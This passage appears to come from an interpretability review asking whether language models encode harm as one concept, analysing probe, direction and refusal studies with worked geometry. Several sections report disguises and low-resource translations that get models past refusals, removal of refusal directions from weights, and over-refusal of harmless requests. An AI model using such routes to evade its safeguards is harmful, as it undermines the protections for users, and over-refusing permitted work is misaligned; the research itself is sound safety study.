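The main tests by Wang and colleagues used only the last layer, so they also checked whether harm is easier to detect in earlier layers. They trained probes on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca at the first, middle and last layers, then tested them on AdvBench. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes caught 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7% of the requests, respectively. The middle layer was slightly better than the last in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but every probe caught less than half of the requests. The results were similar for base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants.

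Changing the classifier made little difference either. On Gemma's activations, logistic regression and a small neural network both reached 99.0% on familiar data but only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. The researchers did not test other token positions.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that a probe's accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B can depend heavily on which token it reads, and that no single position was best for every dataset. The probes covered harmful requests and other malicious inputs, such as instructions hidden in documents. Reading the last token that the chat software appends, instead of the last token of the user's message, raised accuracy on unseen HarmBench requests from 43% to 65%. The same change lowered accuracy on another dataset, llmail, from 71% to 29%.

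Fomin also trained on many more collections, leaving out one at a time and testing on it. Accuracy on the unseen collections averaged about 82%, much better than the results from training on a single harmful collection. AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

The remaining gap supports part of the sceptical view. A separate classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 89% of the time using raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features. Many collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to classify its prompts correctly. Between 28% and 44% of the probes' most important sparse autoencoder features depended on particular collections: their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when Fomin left a collection out.

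A probe can also miss information that the model has. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each collection. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use that understanding. But the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which differ so much in wording that the models could also have relied on wording to answer. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

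Asking the model to classify a prompt can also improve a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input. They read the activation at the end of the instruction and tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC rose by 0.038 when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 0.036 when they were "A" and "B", so the wording of the classes cannot explain most of the gain. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made almost no difference.

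The improvement was largest where activations for harmful prompts from different collections had pointed in different directions. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe's AUROC on an unseen source rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the activations for malicious prompts lined up along a common direction. These results suggest that a model can represent different malicious inputs more uniformly when it has to classify them, but may not do so when it is answering a user. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

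### Better-matched examples

The probes could rely on wording and still fit their training data. If almost every training prompt of a certain form is harmful, a probe can fit the labels by learning either the form or the harm. Its failure on new prompts may therefore result more from its training data than from how the model represents harm. Training a probe on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording is one way to test this.

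Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might be about deploying malware and the other about analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz first used AdvBench and Alpaca requests to compute difference-in-means directions in five models. These directions separated unseen AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, but on the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

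The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless partner in about 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another. At the cut-offs carried over from the original data, the directions caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They seem to have detected dangerous subject matter much better than the user's intent.

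When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs instead, the classifiers recovered the distinction in all three models tested. This is good evidence that the activations contained information that a classifier could ignore and still fit the original training data. That information may not be about harm, because the two requests in a pair still differ in some of their words.

Translating a prompt changes nearly all its words. Balani and Panda trained a probe on English XSTest prompts and applied it to translations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC was 0.993 in French and 0.990 in Spanish, but only 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. The French and Spanish scores are weaker evidence against a reliance on English vocabulary than they appear, because the probe had trained on the English originals of the same prompts. With 450 prompts and 3,584 numbers in each activation, it could have fitted each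 prompt separately, and it would then succeed in French if the model represented a sentence and its translation alike. The scores are therefore better evidence that the model represents translations alike than that the probe can judge a new request.

Tsatsos avoided this problem by leaving whole types of XSTest prompt out of training. For instance, a probe tested on harmless prompts with figurative language had not been trained on those prompts or on their harmful contrasts. Probes on four base models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that used only the text reached 0.73. The probes used information that carried over to new types of prompt and that simple patterns of words or characters did not capture.

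The advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The same probes, trained only on XSTest, reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default cut-off, they flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests, 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless ones, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. We would expect this pattern if the probes responded partly to harm and partly to how alarming a request sounds.

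## Does a shared direction show a shared concept?

Even perfectly matched wording would not settle whether different harms have anything in common inside a model, because one direction can detect every item on an open list, whether or not the items are related. An invented example shows what kind of test would give better evidence.

### One direction for three unrelated harms

Suppose a model has one feature for malware, one for fraud and one for hate speech, with directions at right angles to one another. Each harmful request has the feature for its own kind at strength 1 and neither of the others. Harmless requests have none of the three. The activations are then

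malware (1, 0, 0), fraud (0, 1, 0), hate speech (0, 0, 1), harmless (0, 0, 0)

With equal numbers of each kind of harm, the difference in means is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), or (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) when scaled to length 1. A request's score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, so all three kinds of harmful request score 0.58 and harmless requests score 0. The direction separates the two classes perfectly, although the three harms have no feature in common.

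If a researcher computes the direction from malware and fraud alone, it becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0). Malware and fraud each score 0.71, but hate speech scores 0, the same as a harmless request.

Testing the direction on new malware and fraud requests would not have revealed this problem, because an open list and a general concept do equally well on familiar kinds of request. Testing it on a category that wasn't used to find the direction can distinguish the two.

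### When a common feature is strong enough

Suppose every harmful request also has a common feature of strength c, along a direction g at right angles to all the specific ones. A request of kind i then has the activation

xᵢ = eᵢ + c g

where eᵢ is the direction of its specific feature and has length 1. Harmless requests are still at zero, so the difference in means for m kinds of harm is

r = (1/m)(e₁ + … + e_m) + c g

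Because all these directions are at right angles, most of the terms in each dot product vanish. A familiar kind scores r · xᵢ = 1/m + c², a new kind scores c², and a harmless request scores 0. A cut-off halfway between the class means is at (1/m + c²)/2, so the classifier catches the new kind exactly when

c² > (1/m + c²)/2

Doubling both sides and subtracting c² gives

c² > 1/m

The table shows what happens when the common feature is half as strong as the specific ones (c = 0.5).

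| Kinds used (m) | Score of familiar kinds | Cut-off | Score of a new kind | New kind caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Exactly at the cut-off |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row, but a researcher who used two kinds of harm might conclude that it has no general concept of harm, while one who used eleven might conclude that it does. Averaging over more kinds weakens the features specific to each kind but not the feature they share. Adding more examples of the same two kinds would not have this effect.

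A classifier can also miss requests at its cut-off even when they share the common feature. With two kinds, the new kind scores 0.25 and harmless requests score 0, so AUROC is 1 even though the classifier catches none of the new kind. If activations vary randomly in every direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, the classifier catches about 32% of requests of the new kind, and AUROC falls to about 0.75. Low accuracy on new data, such as Wang and colleagues reported, is therefore compatible with a weak common feature.

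The classifier can also catch a new kind of request when the kinds share no common feature. Suppose c is 0 and the specific direction for privacy violations has a dot product of a with the one for malware and 0 with the others. A privacy request then scores a/m against a cut-off of 1/(2m), so the classifier catches it whenever a is above one half, however many kinds the researcher used. Success on one kind may therefore only mean that the training data included a similar kind. Leaving out each kind in turn, including kinds that have little to do with the rest, is more informative.

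The types of XSTest prompt that Tsatsos left out of training mostly differ from the others in how they use words, such as homonyms or figurative language, so a left-out type does not usually involve a new kind of harm.

The example assumes that the specific features all have the same strength and lie at right angles, that there are equal numbers of each kind, and that every harmless request sits at a single point. The boundary is therefore unlikely to fall at exactly 1/m in a real model. The value of c is relative to the strength of the specific features. If that strength were s, the condition would be c²/s² > 1/m. The result does not depend on using averages, because the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two classes has the same direction and cut-off in this example.

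### The same harmless prompts in every comparison

Researchers also look for a general concept by computing a separate direction for each kind of harm and measuring how similar the directions are. This can be misleading if they compare every kind of harm with the same harmless prompts.

Return to specific features at right angles with no common harm feature, but suppose the harmless prompts now have a feature of their own. They might all be short instructions, for example. If this feature has strength b along a direction h, the difference in means for kind i is

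vᵢ = eᵢ − b h

Any two of these vectors have a dot product of b², because both contain −b h, and each has a squared length of 1 + b². Their cosine similarity is therefore

b² / (1 + b²)

If the harmless prompts' feature is as strong as the specific ones (b = 1), the similarity is 0.5, even though the harms have nothing in common. A shared baseline alone would produce the similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found if b were between about 0.8 and 1.2. It could therefore account for part of the general level of similarity, but it cannot explain why some of their directions were much closer than others.

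If the harms do share a feature of strength c, the formula becomes

(b² + c²) / (1 + b² + c²)

The similarity depends on the two strengths, b and c, in the same way. A high similarity therefore shows that b² + c² is large, but not how much of that sum comes from harm.

Chance can have a similar effect in small samples. The average of ten harmless prompts differs somewhat from the average of all harmless prompts, and every direction computed from those ten includes the same error. Even if two harmful sets and the harmless set had the same true average, the two resulting directions would have a similarity of about 0.5, provided the measured averages had independent errors of the same size.

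Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the problem in language models, using texts about 201 mathematical concepts. When all the concept vectors shared one baseline, their average similarity was between 0.68 and 0.84. Subtracting their average from each vector removed the shared part and reduced the average similarity to 0.00.

The zero is almost automatic, because subtracting the average makes the vectors add up to zero, and such vectors cannot all point the same way. Subtracting the average is useful for studying how concepts differ, but it would remove any real core of harm along with the effect of the baseline, so it cannot show which of the two produced the similarity.

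The similarity between two directions can depend on which speakers' recordings were used to compute them. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. Directions for different emotions were about a third less similar when they came from different speakers than when they came from the same ones. Even so, some remained nearly as similar as could be expected. Anger directions from different speakers had a similarity of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with surprise directions, so 0.60 was close to the highest value anyone could expect.

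For harm, using separate halves of Alpaca would remove the shared chance error, but both directions would still be measured against Alpaca instructions. Matched pairs avoid this shared baseline because each kind of harm is compared with its own harmless requests. A shared component can be large. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a component shared by directions computed from any real text was about 14 times as large as the difference being studied. A paired comparison on identical tokens cancelled it.

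Matching reduces b but may not bring it to zero. The harmless example in each pair often mentions permission or ownership, as when someone backs up their own files, and this would give the baseline a new common feature.

Cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of harm is a poor guide to whether they share a concept, unless we know how the researchers chose the harmless prompts. If those prompts are perfectly matched to the harmful ones, two kinds of harm that share a feature of strength 0.5 have directions with a similarity of only 0.2. That feature is still strong enough for a classifier trained on eleven kinds of harm to detect a new one. With unmatched prompts, the similarity can be 0.5 even when there is no common feature of harm.

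The baseline also affects the held-out category test. Repeating the earlier derivation with harmless prompts at b h instead of zero gives two conditions:

- The classifier catches a new kind of harm when b² + c² > 1/m.
- It wrongly flags a harmless request that lacks the baseline feature when b² > 1/m + c².

A classifier could therefore pass the test by detecting that a request differs from the harmless training prompts. To rule this out, researchers need to test the classifier on harmless requests from another source, preferably ones that resemble the new kind of harm.

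### Fifty-five kinds of harm in one direction

Both problems matter for interpreting the study by Shah and colleagues, who found that the directions of 55 probes in Llama 3.1 8B were almost the same. Their harmful prompts came from the collection CategoricalHarmfulQA. They describe ten Alpaca prompts as "a safe baseline", which implies but does not state that every probe used the same ten. If each probe had its own ten, the probes would not share chance errors in the baseline, but they would still share whatever distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful collection.

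If all 55 vectors have the same length and the same similarity s to one another, the share of their combined squared length along the main direction is (1 + 54s)/55. For this share to reach the 95% that Shah and colleagues found in almost every layer, s must be about 0.95 and b² + c² about 18.6. The part common to all the probes would then be more than four times as long as each specific part.

This is only a rough guide, because Shah and colleagues trained their probes rather than subtracting averages. It shows how large the common part is, but not where it comes from. The researchers did not subtract the average of the 55 vectors before the calculation, so anything that distinguished all the harmful prompts from Alpaca would count towards the 95%.

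If the common part represents harm, the probes should recognise harmful requests from other collections. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless maths problems from GSM8K. Average accuracy was about 0.65, compared with 0.90 on prompts held out from the original collections and 0.5 for guessing. The maths problems should also have been easy to classify as harmless, because they look nothing like requests for dangerous help.

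Most of the errors were harmful requests that the probes missed, mainly in the early and late layers. Probes in the intermediate layers detected HarmBench requests at a high rate, which is some evidence that they had learned more than the style of one collection. But a single direction also dominated in the early and late layers, where detection was poor, so the 95% figure does not show that the probes generalize to other harmful requests.

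To classify the new requests, the researchers combined the probes with a maximum rule:

harm score(x) = the largest of σ(w_k · x + t_k) over the 55 probes

Here w_k holds the weights of probe k, t_k is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A request counts as harmful if it scores high enough on any one probe, such as the probe for employment scams, weapons, or racial hate. The list is open, so a researcher could add a 56th kind of harm without changing the other probes.

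Shah and colleagues' 55 probes have such similar weights that they probably amount to far fewer than 55 distinct alternatives. If the weights were identical, the probe with the largest constant would always give the highest score, making the other 54 redundant.

The words that activate the probes also suggest that the common part reflects something besides harm. Shah and colleagues ranked words from 300 passages by their probe scores. Nine of the top ten words were the same for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19, including "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". These words suggest news reports more than weapons or stolen data. The employment scam probe did better on a passage the researchers wrote themselves, picking out phrases such as "confidential company databases".

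The parts specific to each subtype show little sign of being meaningful either. The researchers grouped the 55 weight vectors automatically and compared the groups with the collection's own broader categories of harm. Agreement averaged 0.0003 across layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because each subtype had ten prompts, the specific parts may be mostly sampling error.

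Removing the dominant direction from five layers barely changed the proportion of safe answers Llama gave to 100 harmful requests, which rose from 89% to 91%. Removing all 55 directions had the same result. If Llama relied on the dominant direction to recognise harm and refuse, we would expect the proportion to fall. Steering along the direction had a much larger effect, but it is weaker evidence of what Llama ordinarily relies on.

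### General and specific concepts

The idea that fraud is general harm plus something specific has a close counterpart in work on ordinary nouns. According to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain that this arrangement is appealing because moving from "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal the model represents without making the thing represented less likely to be an animal. If harm worked the same way, moving from fraud to malware would leave the general harm component unchanged, and harm · (fraud − harm) would equal 0.

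Unfortunately, an open list can also satisfy this equation. As in the earlier example of 11 unrelated kinds of harm, let the harm vector be the average μ of m specific directions at right angles. Then μ · eᵢ = 1/m and μ · μ = 1/m, so

μ · (eᵢ − μ) = 0

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a critique of the work on nouns, found the same kinds of right angles and polytopes in random collections of words. In reply, one of the original researchers described a further test with shuffled concepts. The narrower concept might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the broader one those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". These meaningless concepts also produced right angles, only because the broader set contained the narrower one. When the researchers estimated the two concepts' vectors from different words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled concepts but remained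 for the real ones.

This control is good evidence against arbitrary groupings, but it would not rule out an open list of harms. If a researcher estimated the fraud vector from some fraud requests and the harm vector from others, both sets would still have the fraud feature, and the equation above would still hold. To test for an open list, the researcher has to estimate the harm vector without any fraud requests. If harm is an open list, that vector would share no component with the fraud vector.

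Nava and Wyart show how hierarchical geometry can arise without a special mechanism. They assume that words closer together in a hierarchy appear near each other more often, and confirm this in text. They then prove that, under this assumption, the main directions of variation among word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word, and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from which words occur together.

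A shared direction for harm may be real and robust without showing that the model has a shared concept of harm. Words for scams, weapons and abuse may occur in similar contexts, such as crime reports and content policies. The direction could reflect those contexts, whether or not the model uses a general concept of harm when it generates an answer.

Cosine similarity is also symmetrical, so it cannot show which of two concepts includes the other. It gives fraud and harm the same score in either order, even though all fraud is harmful and not all harm is fraud. Gangloff tested this with mathematics, where the relations are exact. For instance, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. The concept vectors reflected how closely related two concepts were but not which included the other, and word statistics from the same texts captured the closeness at least as well. However, a probe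 on the activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure. The models therefore represented more about inclusion than their concept vectors showed, and the same could be true of harm.

### Testing abstraction in the brain

Neuroscientists have used a version of the held-out category test to study abstraction in animals. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses and the rewards depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning. The four images and two contexts gave eight types of trial.

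To find out whether the neurons represented context in an abstract form, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the context on some types of trial, such as rewarded ones, and tested it on others, such as unrewarded ones. They call its accuracy on the other types *cross-condition generalisation performance*, and count a variable as abstract if this accuracy is significantly better than it would be with the trial types at random positions.

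Random positions are a useful comparison because ordinary decoding works very well with them. With enough neurons, each type of trial has its own pattern of activity, and a linear classifier can separate almost any four types from the other four. But what it learns does not apply to types it has not seen. The example of three unrelated harms has the same structure, with kinds of harm in place of types of trial.

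Bernardi and colleagues trained classifiers to identify context from activity in monkeys' brains. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier trained on all types of trial had an accuracy of about 0.9, but accuracy on types left out of training (cross-condition accuracy) was no better than chance. Shortly before the image appeared, cross-condition accuracy was lower in all three brain areas studied on trials where the monkeys went on to make an error. The accuracy of classifiers trained on all types did not differ significantly between correct and error trials.

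They also measured whether the direction from one context to the other was parallel across different pairs of trial types. For harm, the equivalent is to measure how similar the directions are across matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The abstract variables did not always form tight clusters, so a test for clustering alone would have missed some of them. Likewise, malware and hate speech requests could lie far apart in activation space and still differ from their harmless counterparts in a similar direction.

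A simulation shows how training can create such a geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even and as greater than 4 or not. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a classifier could recover all 35 from the network's last hidden layer. But the classifier generalised to digits left out of its training only for the two divisions the network had been trained on.

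Learning seems to have a similar effect in the brain. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that a classifier for context generalised from one set of coloured stimuli to another after the animals learned the task. At the start of learning, neurons selective for context with one set of colours tended not to be selective for it with the other.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapted the monkeys' task for language models, replacing the images with nonsense words such as "baf". In some sessions, a model inferred from a single error that the context had changed and switched its responses to the other words too. In others, it relearned each word separately. Cross-condition generalisation of context was associated with the sessions that showed this inference, mainly in the middle and higher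 layers. Training that directly encouraged this geometry made such inferences 2.7 times as common, so the geometry probably contributes to the behaviour.

These results support using held-out category tests for harm, but the digit network had learned from all eight digits. The researchers withheld some digits only from the classifier. Similarly, leaving fraud out of a probe's training data does not remove it from the model's safety training, so these tests share a limitation with the Haiku study.

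## Are harm and refusal one category or two?

Most requests that researchers label "harmful" are also requests that chat models refuse, so researchers can easily mistake a refusal direction for a harm direction, or the reverse. If so-called harm directions are really refusal directions, different harms may have little in common in the model's representations except that they lead to refusal. The two labels sometimes differ. A chat model may refuse a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, or because the model lacks some information or ability, and it may answer a harmful one.

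Suppose that harm shifts an activation by a vector a, and that being about to refuse shifts it by a vector b at right angles to a. There are then four groups of requests:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | a + b | a |
| Harmless request | b | 0 |

The usual difference in means compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which gives a + b. More examples from these two groups would not help separate a from b. Researchers also need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

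### Two tokens, two groupings

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used all four groups. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the tokens that the chat software adds after the instruction. At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests it answered and which was closer to the harmless requests it refused.

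Zhao and colleagues found that requests grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, requests grouped instead by whether the model refused them.

The grouping at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model is about to produce the first word of its answer and the activation has to contain something about whether that word begins an apology. The grouping at the end of the instruction is more informative, because harmless requests that models refuse tend to sound alarming. If the clusters reflected only alarming words, we would expect these requests to fall closer to the harmful cluster.

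### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had looked for their refusal direction. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless instructions, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting refusals.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They state what the user wants, then ask the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly", a typical way to begin a helpful answer, rather than "No", which is closer to a refusal. The table shows their examples.

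| The user wants to | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which amounts to calling the request harmless. If the refusal direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The harm direction changed the model's answers about harm in the way its name suggests.

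In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is not refusing. A model that refused would decline to answer the question, so the test might show that the refusal direction fails to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They thought it might work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. They considered it worth studying whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only learn to produce such words. The reader also asked what would happen if the prompt did not require one of the two words. The researchers expected some answers like "No" and some real refusals.

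This objection weakens the claim that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, because a direction that only made negative words more likely would give the same results. It weakens the claim about harm much less, because the harm direction made the model answer "Certainly", which a tendency towards negative words cannot explain. A general tendency to agree cannot explain it either, because the same direction makes models refuse ordinary harmless instructions. Repeating the test with the two answer words swapped would be a useful check.

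### How different are the two directions?

In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* reports that the similarity also varies by layer in Llama 3.1 8B. It peaks around layer 12, where the two directions are closely entangled, and they are nearly at right angles by layer 27. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could reasonably conclude that harm and refusal are the same thing.

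The angle between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence for two concepts, because reading the same requests in a different way can also change the direction. Llorente-Saguer read activations in two ways, taking either the highest values across a prompt's tokens or the last token alone, and got directions about 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3. Yet each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9, even on activations read in the other way. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the measurements do not determine whether the directions reflect two features or two views of one feature. The same caution applies to the figure of 0.1, since the two directions it compares come from different tokens.

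Llorente-Saguer has better evidence that harm and refusal are separate, from publicly available models whose refusal direction other people had removed from the weights. Probes detected harm as well in these models as in the original chat models (AUROCs within 0.003), and about as well in the base models. Information about harm therefore does not depend on the refusal direction. The probes may still have relied partly on wording, since their training data came from AdvBench and Alpaca, but they also separated harmful requests from harmless XSTest prompts that sound alarming.

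Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. This fits the idea that many specific harms lead to a standard refusal. But the choice of token may explain part of the difference. Harm directions are taken from the last word of the instruction, which changes with the topic, while refusal directions are taken from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every request. We would therefore expect harm directions to contain more topic information whether or not the harms themselves differ.

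### From harm features to refusal features

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, something must connect the two. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for this connection in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they found the 20 features that most affected refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. The researchers called these refusal features and the rest harm features.

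The researchers then reversed the harm features, which weakened the refusal features on the tokens at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Intervening on random sets with 100 times as many features weakened the refusal features by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as a typical refusal does, also fell much more when the researchers changed the harm features than when they changed the random sets. Harm features therefore seem to contribute to refusal, as the features for particular dangers do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

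The study does not show that general harm and refusal are separate, because a feature that responded to every kind of harm would appear on all seven lists and, by the study's definitions, count as a refusal feature. The researchers also started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, so they could have missed harm features that have little to do with refusing.

The multiple-choice experiment behind Anthropic's "refuse and redirect" feature avoids this problem, because the researchers identified harm detection and refusal by the kinds of text that activate each feature. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Haiku still seemed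 to represent which answer was right, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the right one in about 93% of cases.

When Haiku answers a normal question, some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the correct answer forward. After a statement of harmful intent, the refuse-and-redirect feature and separate harm-detection features together reduced these heads' attention to the correct answer. Turning down the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%.

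Turning down a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably have the same effect. Turning that feature up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene at more layers and earlier ones. They suggest that Haiku may assess harm across many layers before the result reaches a more compact refusal mechanism. They describe these findings as preliminary. Some of the input to the refuse-and-redirect feature also came from parts of the activations that their features did not capture.

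### Harm without refusal

Another test is whether the harm signal disappears along with the refusal when people disguise harmful requests so that models answer them. *HARC* compares three kinds of disguise in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27. With the first, activations were still strong in the harm direction but not in the refusal direction. With the second, the refusal direction was active but the harm direction was not. The third suppressed both. The two signals can therefore vary independently. The second result also counts against the idea that the refusal direction decides whether a model refuses, because the model answered these requests.

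The paper then trains models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the disguises fell to about a fifth of its original level, and over-refusal also fell slightly. This suggests that models do not need to keep harm and refusal separate to answer harmless requests. However, the training also included examples of refusals and a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests, so the coupling may not be the only cause of these improvements.

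Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build Latent Guard, a prototype classifier that labels a request by whether its activation at the last token of the instruction is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to classify requests and answers. On harmful requests that used persuasion techniques to get past Qwen2's refusals, they report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

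Every request in this comparison was harmful, so accuracy means the share that each detector flagged. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that models had refused, and Latent Guard did well on these too. But it did worse than Llama Guard 3 on plainly worded requests in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.994. When each detector was set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful ones and Latent Guard caught 58%. These results suggest that the model's own harm signal is most useful when the wording of a request hides its purpose.

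### Languages in which the harm signal fails

A model may also fail to refuse because it never represents the request as harmful. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They paired each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless one of similar structure and length, and machine-translated the pairs into 17 other languages. They trained a separate probe to detect harm in each language, so a probe could not fail just because it had been trained on English. That may have happened when Balani and Panda applied an English probe to Amharic.

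For languages with at least a moderate amount of training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.85 or more from the early layers onwards. In some of these languages, the models still rarely refused. Qwen, for instance, refused only 4% of the requests translated into Swahili. The researchers attribute this to a harm signal that is present but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

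In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the late layers of all three models, so the harm representation seems to fail before refusal becomes relevant. The failure may not be specific to harm, though. A model that understands little Yoruba would also struggle to represent the topic of a request, and poor machine translations could have the same effect. Ifebi and colleagues also counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so some may have missed the point of the request. Training probes for topic in the same languages would help to separate a failure to recognise harm from a failure to understand the request.

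The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. The probes also worked in Swahili, so these activations contain information about harm even when the model does not refuse. Both tokens therefore carry information about harm and refusal, but they differ in which is stronger.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared the strength of the harm signal at the end of the instruction with the strength of the refusal signal at the end of the prompt across 18 languages. If harm simply fed into refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two strengths were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). The researchers take this as evidence that the signals are separate. The negative correlations are hard to reconcile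 with a simple path from harm to refusal, although 18 languages is a small sample.

### Over-refusal as a mismatch

When a model refuses a harmless request, it may have wrongly judged the request to be harmful, or it may have refused without judging it harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes over-refusal as a tendency to misclassify harmless prompts as toxic, which is the first explanation. Zhao and colleagues' clustering supports the second, because the model's representations of refused harmless requests at the end of the instruction tended to group with those of other harmless requests. Each explanation could be right for different requests, and a harm detector such as Latent Guard could be used to sort the requests accordingly.

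Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that over-refusal has its own geometry. They gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks that involved sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Then they computed two directions:

- harmful refusal = average of refused harmful requests − average of answered harmless requests
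- over-refusal = average of refused harmless requests − average of answered harmless requests

At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. Over-refused requests stayed close to other requests for the same task, and the over-refusal direction varied between tasks. The researchers conclude that a single direction cannot capture over-refusal.

A similarity of 0.41 does not require two ways of refusing, however. In the notation of the earlier table, the first direction is a + b and the second is b, so

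cosine similarity = |b| / √(|a|² + |b|²)

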